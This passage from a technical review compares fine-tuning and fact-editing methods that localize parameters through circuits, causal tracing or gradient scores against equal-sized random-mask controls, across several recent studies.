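| T5-Small | 65.04 | 64.21 | 65.04 | 43.06 | 54.70 | 39.64 |
| T5-Large | 75.37 | 75.84 | 79.07 | 41.54 | 44.33 | 37.20 |

On single tasks, before any combination, TaLoS roughly matched LoTA. Its advantage when combining tasks therefore doesn't come simply from learning less.

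#### Is low sensitivity the reason?

Low sensitivity alone is not an adequate explanation. Suppose increasing weight A by 1 raises the outputs for both the target task and another task by 1, while increasing weight B by 1 raises both by 0.1. To raise the target output by 0.5, training must move A by 0.5 or B by 5. Either way, the output for the other task also changes by 0.5. A weight limits interference only if it affects the other task less *relative to the target*. If TaLoS selects weights that have little effect on any task, training must move them farther or change more of them to get the same effect on the target, and this could still disturb other tasks.

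TaLoS may instead work because it keeps training close to linear, meaning that the gradients barely change as the weights move. Iurada and colleagues observed this behaviour in TaLoS but not consistently in LoTA. They also tested linearized fine-tuning, which trains all the weights in a first-order approximation of the model. On the two image models in the table, it reduced accuracy on the removed task to 11.20% and 10.86%, almost the same as TaLoS, even though it doesn't select any weights. When adding tasks, TaLoS beat it by three points in ViT-B/32 but by almost nothing in ViT-L/14. Near-linear training could therefore explain much of the result for these image models, especially for removal.

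The location of the selected weights is another possible explanation. In the models whose masks Iurada and colleagues plotted, TaLoS selected mainly query and key matrices, while LoTA's selections were spread more widely. A random subset of the query and key weights might do just as well, but they did not run this control. They did test DARE, which randomly deletes entries from a finished task vector and scales up the rest. On ViT-B/32 it scored 70.88% when adding tasks, about the same as full fine-tuning. Making the vector sparse after training evidently doesn't reproduce the benefit, but this doesn't show what a random mask *during* training would do.

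A rule that favors query and key matrices could also be a strong control for combining tasks but a weak one for learning arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues trained one type of matrix at a time in LLaMA-2-7B, the query or key matrices gave much worse arithmetic results than the value matrices or the MLP's expanding and shrinking matrices.

LIFT also preserved other abilities better than full fine-tuning, even though it trains influential weights. After arithmetic training, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored more than 5 points higher on commonsense reasoning with LIFT than with full fine-tuning, and 12 points higher than with LoRA. LIFT and TaLoS thus both seem to protect other abilities, although they select weights for opposite reasons. Since both freeze most of the model, only a comparison with random masks can show how much protection either selection rule adds.

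### A learned mask against two random masks

*Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (Xiong, Cheng and Fu, 2026) compares its mask, which selects the weights to train, with random masks in an image-generation experiment. The aim was to teach a model a new style while preserving its general ability. The method temporarily deletes weights and learns which deletions do the least damage to ordinary images. It then restores these weights and trains them on the new style. The mask doesn't depend on the style, so it can be reused for other styles.

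They compared this mask with two random ones, each with 12 million trainable weights. The weights in one came from all eligible layers, while those in the other came only from the linear layers in the attention and feed-forward blocks, as in the learned mask. KID measures how far the generated images are from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

| Mask | KID on the new style | KID on ordinary images |
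|---|---|---|
| Random, all layers | 22.90 | 6.01 |
| Random, linear layers only | 20.94 | 6.09 |
| Learned, linear layers only | 20.06 | 5.67 |

On the new style, the learned mask beats the global random one by 2.84. Restricting the random draw to linear layers recovers 1.96 of this, or 69%. The learned mask also distributes its weights unevenly among those layers, so a random subset matched to it layer by layer might recover more. Only the remaining 0.88 could reflect the choice of individual weights, and it could instead come from this uneven distribution or an unlucky random draw.

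Differences on ordinary images are even smaller, at about 0.4, with reported standard deviations of about 4. Xiong and colleagues report that their method works over a range of learning rates, but a fair comparison also requires tuning the learning rate for the random masks. If several random masks were drawn and each was trained at its best learning rate, the small lead might grow, shrink or disappear.

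Xiong and colleagues' main experiments also test the common assumption that changing small weights does little harm. They compare the learned mask with SaRA, an existing method that trains weights with small absolute values. In the experiments on WikiArt, a dataset of paintings, they measured damage to ordinary images with FID, another distance for which lower is better. With 1.6 million trained weights, SaRA scored 18.5, slightly better than the learned mask's 19.2. With 21.4 million, SaRA scored 33.2 and the learned mask scored 18.5. With 50 million, SaRA scored 55.7 and a learned mask that drew from all layers scored 22.8.

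SaRA learned the new style better than the learned mask at the largest budget, so part of the damage may come from learning more. Still, initially small weights can become large during training. A control made of the smallest weights may look harmless at one budget but do severe damage at another.

### Greedy and random choices of whole layers

Gradient selection can fail outright when it chooses whole layers and repeats the choice at every step. In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed for a training method that calculates two gradients per step. The method first moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient there to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

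Their version uses only some of the layers at each step. It is more likely to select layers that have recently had large gradients, but every layer keeps at least a small chance, so training can return to layers whose gradients were temporarily small. They compared this adaptive rule with two simpler rules on DeiT-Small, an image model with 21.7 million parameters. The greedy rule always selected the layers with the largest gradients, and the random rule gave all layers the same chance.

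Training failed to converge with the greedy rule, which never selected 137 of the 200 layers in the first epoch (one pass through the data). Random selection scored 97.93% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.12% for the adaptive rule. On CIFAR-100, random selection scored 86.19% and the adaptive rule scored 87.83%. These scores are averages over three seeds, and the 1.6-point gap on CIFAR-100 is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.08.

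But the adaptive rule probably trained more parameters per step than random selection did. It was set to select 20% of the layers, but these contained about 47% of the model's parameters. A uniform random draw of 20% of the layers would contain 20% of the parameters on average. The rule probably tends to favour large layers because the gradient norm combines the gradients of all the weights in a layer. To separate the effect of selection from that of training more parameters, Cheng and colleagues would need a random control that trains the same number of parameters per step and ideally selects large layers equally often.

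Many fixed masks also freeze most of a model and train well, so leaving most layers untrained can't alone explain the greedy rule's failure. Gradient masks also worked in the Stable Diffusion experiments, where the selection of individual weights stayed fixed. The failure is therefore evidence against repeatedly using noisy gradient scores from each batch to choose which whole layers to train, but it is little evidence about a gradient subset chosen once from a larger sample.

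### Reinforcement learning may favour different weights

Most of these comparisons use supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from given examples. Results from reinforcement learning suggest that the ranking of selection rules could change under that kind of training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that the two kinds of training change different parts of parameter space. On tasks with several rounds of interaction or tool use, reinforcement learning left the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged and only slightly rotated the directions with the largest singular values. LIFT rotates these directions more than full supervised fine-tuning does.

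On this basis, *The Path Not Taken* predicts that sparse and low-rank methods aligned with the strongest patterns will transfer poorly to reinforcement learning. LIFT is one such method, so the weights it selects might do better than a random subset in supervised training but worse in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues leave combining LIFT with reinforcement learning as an open question.

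The prediction fits the success of Adewuyi and colleagues' random masks, which don't favour the strongest patterns. But those masks barely overlapped, so their success also suggests that training can use weights other than the ones that change when none are frozen. Freezing the other weights may likewise force training to find a good solution through the strongest patterns.

A direct test would compare training LIFT's weights with training a set from the weaker patterns and several random subsets. Each subset would have the same number of weights in each matrix and its own tuned learning rate. If LIFT's weights did worse than the random ones in reinforcement learning, beating a LIFT control there would be weaker evidence for a localization than beating a random control.

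## Do circuits and causal scores pick better parameters for fine-tuning than the controls?

Parameters chosen from the starting model's circuits or causal scores usually do about as well as a random subset of the same size. However, causal selection beat random selection on arithmetic in one study and on a Swahili extraction task, though it lost to activation norm on the Swahili task. The largest leads over random subsets come from methods that train the model, at least briefly, before choosing the parameters.

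### Patching scores against four cheap rules

Ha Xuan and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing a patching score against random, magnitude, gradient and activation-norm selection in Ministral-8B. In the main task, the model reads a Swahili sentence and lists the people, organizations, places and dates in it. The list must be in JSON, with each entity's text, type and position.

To score the components, they changed a name or its type in each prompt, which also changed the correct answer. They kept a pair of prompts only if the model gave the original answer a probability of at least 0.55 on the original prompt and at most 0.45 on the changed one. A component's score is the share of the lost log-probability that patching restores, averaged over up to 64 prompt pairs, with 0.05 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. The version they used for training also patches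 a few pairs of high-scoring components in each layer, because a backup component can hide the effect of patching a single one. The results from these component pairs are added to the score with a weight of 0.4.

They trained LoRA adapters on the selected components for one epoch of 1,024 examples. The main budget was 0.25%, or about 15 million adapter parameters, with three seeds for each rule. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of listed entities that are correct with the share of true entities that the model finds. They also ran single-seed experiments at a 1.0% budget, on extraction and on English-to-Swahili translation. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

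| Selection rule | Extraction F1, 0.25% budget (mean ± SD) | Exact format, 0.25% budget | Extraction F1, 1.0% budget | Translation BLEU, 1.0% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 0.539 ± 0.004 | 71.8% | 0.604 | 11.33 |
| Causal | 0.511 ± 0.003 | 67.3% | 0.583 | 11.17 |
| Magnitude | 0.496 ± 0.057 | 67.7% | 0.614 | 11.28 |
| Random | 0.433 ± 0.034 | 59.5% | 0.600 | 11.04 |
| Gradient (Fisher) | 0.338 ± 0.045 | 48.0% | – | – |

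At the smaller budget, activation norm outperforms causal selection by 0.028 and takes less compute. The gap is nearly ten times the standard error across seeds, so training noise is unlikely to explain it. The magnitude runs varied so much that their score can't be distinguished from the causal score.

The lead of 0.078 over random selection is less certain than its 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.107 suggests, because Ha Xuan and colleagues calculated that interval by pooling test predictions across seeds. A t-test on the three seed averages for each rule gives a p-value of about 0.06. Three seeds would be too few for a rank test even if each used a new random subset.

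Gradient selection did much worse than random selection. The causal mask beat gradient selection by 0.173, more than twice its lead over random selection, so a researcher who had run only the gradient control would have reported the larger lead.

At the larger budget, the causal mask has the lowest F1 of the four, but the order means little with only one seed. The translation scores are within 0.3 BLEU of each other, and the 95% interval for causal minus random runs from −0.59 to 0.81. That interval is too wide to show that the two masks perform equally well, unless a difference of 0.8 BLEU would be unimportant. Ha Xuan and colleagues note that a model scoring only 11 BLEU may translate too poorly for the choice of mask to make a visible difference.

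#### Format and content

Ha Xuan and colleagues explain the extraction results by separating the answer's format from its content. Every answer needs the same braces and field names, so the components that produce them are active on every prompt, and ranking by activation norm selects them. Patching instead favours components that respond when a name changes. If this explanation is right, activation norm should work better than patching on tasks that require strict formatting.

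The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Activation-norm runs produced the exact format more often, but causal runs passed a looser format check significantly more often (403 of 600 examples against 384, p = 0.027). On the score meant to capture content, causal selection led by only 0.208 to 0.202, well within the variation between seeds. That score is also hard to interpret, because it is supposed to require only the right span of text, yet it is less than half the F1 that requires both the right span and the right type. Perhaps it also requires exact character positions, which language models often get wrong.

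#### Coarse adapters and unequal information

Because the heads in a layer share weight matrices, selecting one head puts adapters on the whole layer's query and output matrices. The paper lists sizes for three related masks, which contain 221 to 224 components each. The model has only 36 MLP blocks, so at least 185 of the components in each mask must be heads. A random mask of that size would leave a given layer without any selected head less than 1% of the time, so fine-tuning with it would train the query and output matrices in practically every layer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the choice of individual heads matters.

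The parameter counts may not match either. Adapters of the stated ranks (4 for attention and 8 for MLP) on every attention and MLP matrix in the model would have about 18 million parameters. But the paper gives about 60 million for the 1.0% budget, so it probably counts a separate adapter for each selected head. If so, masks with the same stated budget could have trained different numbers of parameters. At the larger budget, the masks may also have produced nearly the same set of adapters, which would help explain their similar scores.

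The causal rule used task prompts, while the random rule did not. This could explain part of the causal rule's advantage over the random rule, but not why it did worse than activation norm, which also used task prompts. All the masks used the same learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which may have been too low for the random mask.

Noise in the patching scores probably doesn't explain why the causal mask did worse. When Ha Xuan and colleagues repeated the single-component scoring with another seed, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.999. The selected heads overlapped less, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.56, because many heads near the cut-off had similar scores.

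### Circuits against random components

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues used whole circuits instead of separate patching scores. They trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions. The circuit mask left 800 components trainable, about a fifth of the total. The random control had the same number of trainable components and the same ratio of attention to MLP components.

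The circuit mask and the random mask both beat full fine-tuning, but the circuit mask had no substantial advantage over the random one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain came from having fewer parameters to optimize.

It is unclear how much the model learned in these runs. The paper says arithmetic accuracy did not rise above its starting level, but elsewhere it puts that level below 40%, and the masked runs reached more than 70%. The OpenBookQA scores are a bigger problem because they stayed between 24% and 27% in the masked runs, and guessing would give 25%. The experiment therefore can't show whether either mask protected the model's ability to answer these questions.

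#### Do larger circuits beat random ones?

Chen and colleagues say that the circuit does surpass the random control once it is large enough, with the best results at about 3,000 to 3,500 components. They tested nine sizes from 500 to 4,000:

| Accuracy over nine sizes | Circuit | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, average | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Arithmetic, range | 71–76% | 72–75% |
| OpenBookQA, average | 25.3% | 25.0% |
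| OpenBookQA, range | 24–27% | 24–27% |

These results don't support the claim. The averages differ by 0.3 points, and accuracy does not rise steadily with size for either mask. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between seeds, so a lead of a few points at one size could easily be chance.

Even a reliable lead at 3,500 components would be weak evidence for localization, because a circuit of that size contains nearly 80% of the components by the paper's estimate. Two masks that each contain 80% of the components must share at least 60% of all components, and a random mask of that size would share an average of 64% of them with the circuit.

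#### A circuit that matters but need not be trained

A circuit could tie with the controls because the localization method found the wrong components. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) made this less likely in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* by testing the circuit before training it. They located the attention heads that Llama-3.2 models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, then trained those heads on 25 to 100 examples in each of four related languages, such as Javanese.

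The method splits each head's activation into its average over a balanced set of examples and the deviation caused by the current input. It then scores each head by an estimate of how far the deviation pushes the output towards the correct label and away from the others. It works backwards from the output, selecting the highest-scoring heads first and then the earlier heads that contribute to them.

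The heads in the circuit clearly matter for the original task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the circuit contained on average 63 of the 512 heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 54% and 4%.

Training them, however, was hardly better than training random heads from outside the circuit. The scores below are accuracies in percent, averaged over four seeds and several training-set sizes:

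| Test after training | 1B, circuit | 1B, random | 3B, circuit | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in the new languages | 54.4 | 53.6 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Sentiment in Indonesian | 69.5 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| Emotion in Indonesian | 40.2 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 33.5 |
| Topic in Indonesian | 69.3 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 70.3 |

Circuit selection leads consistently only on emotion, by three to four points. The topic test is a poor measure of preservation because accuracy on it rose sharply, from 51.3% and 20.0%.

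Most of the protection on the emotion test comes from freezing the other parameters. Full fine-tuning reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 6.1%. Accuracy was 30 points higher when only random heads were tuned, and 34 points higher when only the circuit was tuned. Full fine-tuning used the same learning rate as the masks, which may have been too high for it and made it look worse than it should.

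Nur'aini and colleagues describe training the circuit as editing an existing mechanism, and training other heads as recruiting spare capacity. They caution that their random subset is not an independent selection rule, because drawing heads from outside the circuit requires finding the circuit first. But a random draw of 63 heads from all 512 would include only about eight from the circuit, so it would probably perform much the same as theirs.

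Two other controls used the same number of heads. On the new languages in the smaller model, the heads with the most negative scores nearly matched the circuit (53.2%), while heads with scores near zero did worse (50.5%). All these masks also included the normalization parameters, but training those alone gave 50.7%, barely above the starting accuracy of 49.8%, so most of the gain came from the selected heads.

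In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the three controls did slightly better than the circuit on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They averaged 64.5% in the new languages and 73.3% in English, compared with 63.5% and 72.0% for the circuit. The main experiments did not include magnitude, gradient or activation-norm controls.

### Do circuits move during training?

Chen and colleagues explain their tie by arguing that fine-tuning changes which components carry out a task, so a mask based on a circuit found beforehand freezes components that the trained model would have used.

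To measure the change, they patch each connection e between components and record its effect I(e) on the output. The distance between the circuits before and after training is

Σ |I_after(e) − I_before(e)|

summed over all connections and rescaled for each task. After full fine-tuning on induction, this distance was 1.65 for connections in the attention blocks and 0.84 for those in the MLP blocks, in units of 10⁻⁵. On FEVER, a set of factual statements, the distances were 1.15 and 0.46. Circuits also changed when the model already answered every training example correctly.

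*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) provides independent evidence that circuits can move. It follows grammatical agreement in Pythia-1B through pretraining. Early on, a head in layer 15 carried most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Later, a head in layer 13 took over, and most of the neurons in the circuit switched to the new head. But pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, so this example can't show how quickly a circuit becomes outdated during fine-tuning.

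One weakness of the distance measure as evidence about masks is that it includes sampling noise, because circuits found in the same model with different examples also differ. For attention connections in the fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between two such circuits ranged from about 0.45 to 0.88. To account for this noise, Chen and colleagues would need to compare the distance between circuits found before and after training with the distance between two circuits found in an unchanged model with different examples.

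The other weakness is that the distance measures changes in connections, while an update mask selects components. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) followed circuits in Pythia-1.4B as it learned arithmetic and related tasks. Connections changed two to three times as fast as components, and the components were very similar before and after training. If the same components stay important but connect differently, a mask based on the starting circuit could still select the right ones.

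#### Unlearning knowledge and unlearning a skill

If circuits in MLP blocks move less, localization should work better for factual knowledge, which researchers usually associate with those blocks, than for skills that depend on attention. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing two abilities from the model, induction and the hazardous biological knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. They measured forgetting as 100% minus accuracy on the removed ability, and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

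| Ability removed | Update | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Full | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | Full | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit beats the random components by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention for biology, and by 0.3 and 0.8 for induction. The pattern fits the prediction, but the differences are small. Chen and colleagues ran five seeds and say that the results varied little, but they show only a representative outcome. Random components already reached 95% forgetting on induction, which left less room for improvement with a better mask.

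The biology experiment also raises a problem for the explanation. Training only the circuit's components moved the circuit farther than training the whole model did, yet it caused more forgetting. More movement therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse result.

#### Using the circuit found afterwards

A tie with random components could mean that the mask selected the wrong location, or that the location hardly matters. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic and found the circuit in the fine-tuned model. They then trained only that circuit, starting again from the original model. It did clearly better than the original circuit on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA.

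This suggests that some sets of components are better to train than others, at least in this task. But the later circuit contains information from a complete training run, which the random control lacks. The learned mask in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* also used a full run and beat a random one, without any search for a circuit. A fair control here would train the components that changed most in the first run. If that control did as well as the later circuit, the benefit would come from knowing how training proceeds rather than from the causal analysis.

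### Choosing parameters after some training

Finding the later circuit by fine-tuning the whole model first defeats much of the purpose of a restricted update. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues try to predict it instead. They train a copy of the model for one epoch on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, and measure how each causal score starts to change. They then extrapolate:

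future score ≈ current score + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here θ is the original weights, Δθ is their change during the short run, and S is the gradient of the causal score with respect to the weights. K sets how far to extrapolate. The formula averages the rate of change at the start and at the extrapolated end, and the method averages the formula's predictions over ten values of K.

Suppose component A has a score of 0.30 that does not change in the short run, while component B's score rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Selecting by current score picks A. With K = 30 and a constant rate, B's predicted score is 0.40, so the predictive rule picks B.

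They compared five ways of training Mistral-7B. In the weight-level runs, each mask left 20% of the weights trainable. In the component-level runs, every component got a LoRA adapter, and the rule only decided which ones got higher ranks, with an average of 8. The scores are percentages, including the three weight-level logic results given earlier:

| Choice of parameters | Logic, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Logic, components | Arithmetic, components |
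|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.27 | 15.66 | 99.73 | 71.83 |
| Random | 88.31 | 43.77 | 99.64 | 76.41 |
| Causal scores, original model | 87.49 | 55.83 | 99.75 | 83.52 |
| Causal scores after the short run | 92.76 | 87.16 | 99.96 | 99.60 |
| Predicted causal scores | 98.51 | 98.79 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On arithmetic, causal scores from the original model beat random selection by 12 points in the weight-level runs and 7 in the component-level runs. These are the most favourable results here for localizing in the starting model, whereas *Navigating by Old Maps* found a tie. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, including the budget, the type of unit and the attempt in *Navigating by Old Maps* to preserve a second ability. On logic, the original causal scores had an advantage of at most about 0.1 points over random selection in either set of runs.

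The learning rate makes the arithmetic gaps hard to interpret. All the runs used 10⁻⁵, and full fine-tuning reached only 15.66%, while adapters on the same model reached 71.83%. Full fine-tuning evidently trained poorly at this rate, perhaps because the steps were too large. The gaps between masks may therefore partly reflect how well each mask trains at this rate.

The short run changed the weights very little, yet using it to choose the parameters raised weight-level arithmetic accuracy from 55.83% to 87.16%. The run adds information about the direction of training, but an ordinary gradient carries similar information and takes less compute. Comparing the method with a mask of the same budget, made from the largest gradients or weight changes in the same short run, would test whether the causal scores are needed. The paper compares its method with WAGLE, which localizes with gradients and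 reached 66.39% on arithmetic, but this is a comparison of complete methods rather than matched masks.

#### Extra rank for layers whose circuits changed

Wang and colleagues also use information from a finished training run. They compare the circuits before and after fine-tuning, find the five of Pythia-1.4B's 24 layers whose connections changed most, and give those layers LoRA adapters of higher rank. The control gives the extra rank to five random layers. With five seeds, the circuit-based choice beat the random one on all nine versions of their mathematical tasks at both rank settings.

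The consistency is impressive, but the circuit-based runs trained the five selected layers with learning rates chosen for each task. The other layers used 3 × 10⁻⁴ throughout. The paper gives no task-specific rates for the random control. The table shows results for the smaller adapters, with rank 32 in the selected layers and rank 8 in the others.

| Task | Rate in selected layers | Random layers | Circuit-based layers | Gap |
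|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication and division | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.5% | 96.0% | 0.5 |
| Linear functions | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |
| Least common multiple | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 90.4% | 92.6% | 2.2 |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 4 or 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5% | 82.7% | 5.2 |
| Number sequences | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 81.7% | 92.2% | 10.5 |

The gap grows with the learning rate in the selected layers. This could be a coincidence, since the random control was already above 90% on the tasks with small gaps. But if the random layers kept the standard rate, part of the gap on sequences could come from training the selected layers twice as fast. Running the random control with the same rates would settle this.

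### A small circuit that matches training everything

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, report large improvements in mathematical reasoning from training a very small circuit. They first collect a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem from the model. They then feed the model longer and longer beginnings of one solution until one more token changes its final answer. This token marks where the reasoning goes wrong or recovers.

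They then learn a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons. They train the mask so that doubling the selected components' outputs makes the model favour the right token over the wrong one, with a penalty to keep the selection small. They then train only those components to increase the same preference. Each head or neuron counts as one component, although heads and neurons differ greatly in size.

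The controls were LoRA, which used different training data and a different loss, and a version of the method that trained every component. There was no random mask. Accuracy on variations of GSM8K problems, averaged over three seeds for the trained versions, was as follows:

| Model | Before training | Circuit only | All components | Components in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 1.59% |
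| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 0.17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 0.25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 0.44% |

Training the circuit improved accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and training all parameters improved it by 7.5. The gain therefore comes from the training examples and the loss, and the mask adds no accuracy.

The mask might still protect other abilities, but there was little damage to prevent, since neither version lost more than 0.6 points on any of four tests of general knowledge and truthfulness. The difference was clearer when Prakash and colleagues located the tokens with a simpler method. Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when they trained the whole model and 0.4 when they trained only the circuit, though any small mask might have prevented that loss.

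Still, a random mask might not match the circuit's gains in math at such small budgets. If updating a random 0.17% of Gemma-2-9B's components fell well short of 88.1%, that would be evidence that the location matters. Prakash and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their updates over seven values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², so adding random masks with the same tuning would be straightforward.

### Budgets, controls and results

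None of the researchers who ran an equal-sized random control report tuning the control's learning rate separately. The outcomes in the table are for the causal or circuit-based selection.

| Study | Budget | Equal-sized controls | Seeds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha Xuan and colleagues, extraction | 0.25% of parameters | Random, magnitude, gradient, activation norm | 3 | Above random and gradient, not separable from magnitude, below activation norm |
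| Ha Xuan and colleagues, extraction and translation | 1.0% of parameters | Random, magnitude, activation norm | 1 | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues, *Navigating by Old Maps* | 800 components, about a fifth | Random | 5 | No clear lead on arithmetic, small lead when unlearning biology |
| Nur'aini and colleagues | About 12% of heads in the 1B model | Random, lowest-scoring and near-zero heads | 4 | Close to random on sentiment, better on emotion |
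| Chen and colleagues, *Beyond Static Interpretability* | 20% of weights | Random | Not given with the scores | Original model: ahead on arithmetic, not logic. Predicted scores: ahead on both |
| Wang and colleagues | Extra rank in 5 of 24 layers | Random layers | 5 | Ahead on every task, using a finished training run |
| Prakash and colleagues | 0.17–1.59% of components | None | 3 | About equal to training everything |

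## Does localization improve the editing and removal of facts compared with the controls?

Facts might suit localization better than skills do, but causal tracing, the best-known method for locating a fact, barely predicts where an edit will work. A second method finds the MLP blocks the model uses to look up a fact, and edits to those blocks generalize better to questions in a different form than edits to random blocks do. However, editing random blocks is nearly as effective at preventing the old facts from returning after retraining.

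### How causal tracing locates a fact

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt, save the activations and record the probability of "Seattle", which is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The probability falls to 0.001.
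3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved MLP outputs at one token in a few adjacent layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the restored outputs recover, analogous to the patching scores described earlier. A layer's score for a fact is its highest tracing effect at any token.

Meng and colleagues used these scores to choose where to apply their editing method, ROME. ROME adds a rank-one matrix (a column vector times a row vector) to the down-projection matrix of one MLP block, so that the block outputs the new answer when the subject appears. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because the average tracing scores point to the early and middle layers.

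### Do tracing scores predict where an edit works?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing scores with edit success fact by fact, because an average over many facts can point to layer 6 even if many individual facts seem to be stored elsewhere. They used 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20. CounterFact gives each fact a false replacement, which they used ROME to insert at each of nine layers. Every edit changes one matrix of the same size, so the layers serve as equal-budget controls for one another.

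The main measure was the rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98, or 0.95. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

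Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in ROME's results they could predict from the layer they edited, from the tracing effect, or from both:

| Result predicted | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the original prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| New answer on paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Similar facts left unchanged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
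| Old answer erased | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |

The 94.7% figure overstates the importance of the choice of layer. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, layer 28, so failed edits there probably account for most of the variation. Nearly all other edits succeeded, which left little variation for the tracing effect to predict. The paraphrase results are a fairer test because the layer explains much less of the variation there, yet the tracing effect still adds only 2.4 points.

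The tracing effect also explains almost no additional variation in how well a fact is erased, although erasure might seem to depend more on where the fact is. It helped most in an artificial task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. In that task, with fine-tuning of five adjacent layers, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variation from 63.4% to 66.6%. The conclusion also held for a second dataset, a second model and a localization method that sets activations to zero, and even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

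The best layer to edit depends on what the researcher measures. For example, an edit that changes the location a model gives for an island can also make the model describe the island as a university campus. To detect such damage, Hase and colleagues had the original model describe each subject, then measured how improbable those descriptions were under the edited model. Editing later layers generally worked better by this measure, while editing earlier layers worked better by most other measures.

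*LACUNA* cites this work as evidence that successful editing does not depend on targeting the located parameters. The experiments support the narrower claim that causal tracing is a poor guide to which MLP layer to edit for a given fact. They leave open whether another localization method would do better.

### Finding the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case that localization can improve editing. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, because they found that edits based on it often do no better than training the whole model. They explain this by arguing that the model recalls a fact in two stages. As the model processes an athlete's name, early MLP blocks look up the athlete's sport and add it to the vectors for the name. Later heads and MLP blocks then extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

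Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it should favour those in the extraction stage. An edit there might block only one route to the fact, so that the model gives the new answer to the original prompt but the old one to a differently worded question. An edit to the lookup stage should affect every route.

Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For sports facts, they trained a probe (a simple classifier) to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probe's accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they selected the MLP blocks in those layers.

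CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe, so they used path patching, which changes the signal along a single connection between components. They first found the heads and MLP blocks that affect the answer directly, and took these as the extraction stage. They then patched the connections from each MLP block to that stage and kept the blocks with the largest effect on the answer.

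Only the CounterFact version is a causal test. A probe shows in which layers the sport becomes readable, but not which components produce that information. Guo and colleagues found that some attention heads in these layers also affected the sport information, but excluded them because earlier work attributes the main role to MLP blocks.

They then fine-tuned the selected components to give the new answers, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and general text. The comparisons included causal tracing and four baselines: random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. The lookup, causal-tracing and random subsets had the same number of parameters, about 1.1 billion in one CounterFact experiment. The random-MLP baseline is the most informative because it tests whether randomly chosen MLPs would have done as well.

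### Ordinary and rephrased questions

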